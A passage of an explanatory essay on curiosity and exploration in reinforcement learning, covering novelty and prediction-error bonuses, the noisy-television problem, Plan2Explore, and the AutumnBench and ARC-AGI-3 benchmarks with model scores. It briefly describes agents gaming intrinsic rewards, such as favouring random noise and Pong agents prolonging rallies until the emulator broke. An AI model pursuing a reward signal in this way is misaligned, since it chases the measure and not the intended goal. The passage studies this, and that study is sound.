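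Counting visits doesn't work directly with screen images, since an agent may never see exactly the same one twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues instead estimated how familiar each image was. With a bonus for unfamiliar images, a DQN agent reached 15 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two without it. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues had the agent train a network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network for each screen. The agent earns a bonus for screens where the trained network is still inaccurate, which tend to be unfamiliar ones. It averaged 8,152 points in the same game, against 4,753 for people.

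These bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not it learns what its actions do. In *Random Network Distillation*, for example, the agent never has to predict the result of an action.

A bonus for prediction error is closer to curiosity. The agent learns to predict the next observation and receives a bonus equal to its error. As its predictions improve, the bonus shrinks, so the agent has to seek observations it can't yet predict. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Many of the agents made progress in Atari games without receiving the score, partly because the designers of these games reserve new scenes for players who do well. But when two of these agents played Pong against each other, they learned to keep the ball in play, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

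### The noisy television

Prediction error is a poor measure of ignorance when something is truly random. The best prediction for the lamp that switches on or off at random in the four rooms is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the robot has watched. A step north that succeeds nine times in ten has an average squared error of 0.09 once the robot has learned the odds. A robot rewarded for prediction error therefore gets more reward from watching the lamp than from driving around, although it has nothing left to learn from either.

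Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent a remote control that changed the picture at random. The television greatly slowed the agent's progress towards the maze's reward.

Rewarding accurate prediction instead would be no better, because a robot can predict its next camera image perfectly by facing a blank wall. Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal agents had this problem when prediction had too much weight.

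Sutton spoke of increasing understanding, which avoids both traps. By 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber had similarly proposed rewarding the agent for improving its predictions. The agent then gets no reward for watching the lamp once its predictions stop improving, and none for watching the blank wall from the start. But improvement is hard to measure, because the agent has to compare its predictions before and after learning, and a single step changes them very little.

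### Planning to be surprised

Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), bases the bonus on disagreement between predictors instead. The agent trains several small predictors on the same experience from different random starting points. In a part of the floor that the robot has never visited, three of them might put the chance that a step succeeds at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The bonus is the variance of these numbers, about 0.11. For the random lamp, all three eventually predict 0.5, so the variance is zero even though the outcome remains as uncertain as before.

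Most curiosity methods compute the bonus after the agent has reached a new situation. Plan2Explore builds on Dreamer, so it can simulate sequences of actions in its world model and train its policy to go where the predictors are likely to disagree. A robot trained this way could head for an unexplored room three doorways away.

Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore without a task, controlling simulated bodies from camera images. They then supplied a reward function, and the agent trained a policy inside the world model, with no further practice in the environment. It performed almost as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward from the start. When they trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, its model was little use for running backwards or doing flips, whereas Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these tasks.

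Plan2Explore treats knowledge as a goal while it explores, so the strongest reading of Sutton's slogan can be true of an RL agent. But people have to write that goal into the reward, and the policy the agent later trains for a task no longer pursues it. Disagreement can also miss a mistake that all the predictors share. If they all learned the paddle shortcut in Pong, there would be no disagreement to investigate.

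Later methods address other weaknesses. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023) separates the unpredictable part of each outcome from the part that the agent could still learn. Agents using this method explored Montezuma's Revenge well even when the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. Curious agents often discover only low-level interactions, so *SENSEI* (2025) combines model uncertainty with a reward for what a vision-language model rates as interesting. The agent still explores for itself, but its exploration is guided partly by a model trained on human data.

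### Exploring first and answering later

A high score doesn't show how well an agent investigates, so some researchers separate exploration from the task. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose one such procedure, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The agent first explores an environment without reward, for as long as it chooses, and can reset the environment at any time. It is then tested in a modified version.

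Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. For each world there are three tests:

- filling in a hidden part of the final picture in a sequence, by choosing from six options;
- noticing when one of the world's rules has changed;
- planning a series of actions that produces a given pattern.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five language models designed for reasoning. The human score was 90.2 per cent, based on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents an engaged participant more than an average one. OpenAI's o3 did best of the five models with 27.5 per cent, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 39.9 per cent. Each model had only one attempt per problem.

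When exploring, people used about a quarter of their distinct actions to reset the world or wait to see what would happen, while every model used less than 7 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as if checking a hypothesis. People also triggered 92.5 per cent of the worlds' rules at least once, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the models. Most models scored better where they had triggered more of the rules.

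The models also had problems besides exploration. Some detected that observations in the test contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still relied on those rules. This supports Sutton's complaint that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent that had the exact program behind each world, so it had nothing to discover. It still did much worse than people on all three tests because it had trouble reasoning about hidden events and planning far ahead.

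### From below 1 per cent to 100

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a harder test of exploration, in March. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The latest results come from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

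| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | All frontier models | Below 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of this rise comes from how the models were connected to the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the larger version of GPT-6, scored 99.9 per cent with such features and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also made the human baseline easier to match. The baseline was originally the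 second-best player, which rewarded luck, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

Even so, with the full features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, extended the program to handle combat and moving guards, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

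This is strong evidence against Sutton's claim that language models have no real predictions and don't adjust when they are wrong. Astra's weights stay fixed during a game, so it doesn't learn in the way he thinks necessary, but it does revise an explicit model of the game. It also comes close to what Javed asked for, since it builds its own simulator and plans with abstractions that nobody gave it. Some developers now require their agents to build a model like this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho, which solved all the public games using a world model that was written as a program and tested by trying to falsify it.

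These results are consistent with the big world hypothesis. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. An agent can write down the complete rules of such a game, but Sutton and Javed think this is impossible for the real world.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI and Qwen's developers say they included RL in the training of o3 and Qwen3, two of the models that did badly on AutumnBench, so RL alone doesn't guarantee good exploration. ARC Prize reports how Astra played but not how OpenAI trained it. All these models also learned from huge amounts of text, including many descriptions of people testing hypotheses. Neither benchmark compares the same model before and after RL.

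The scores also don't show that any model values understanding for its own sake. In AutumnBench, the models know what kind of test will follow, so exploring is a way to pass it. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did. The benchmark penalises wasted actions, so a player that investigated a rule it didn't need would have scored lower.
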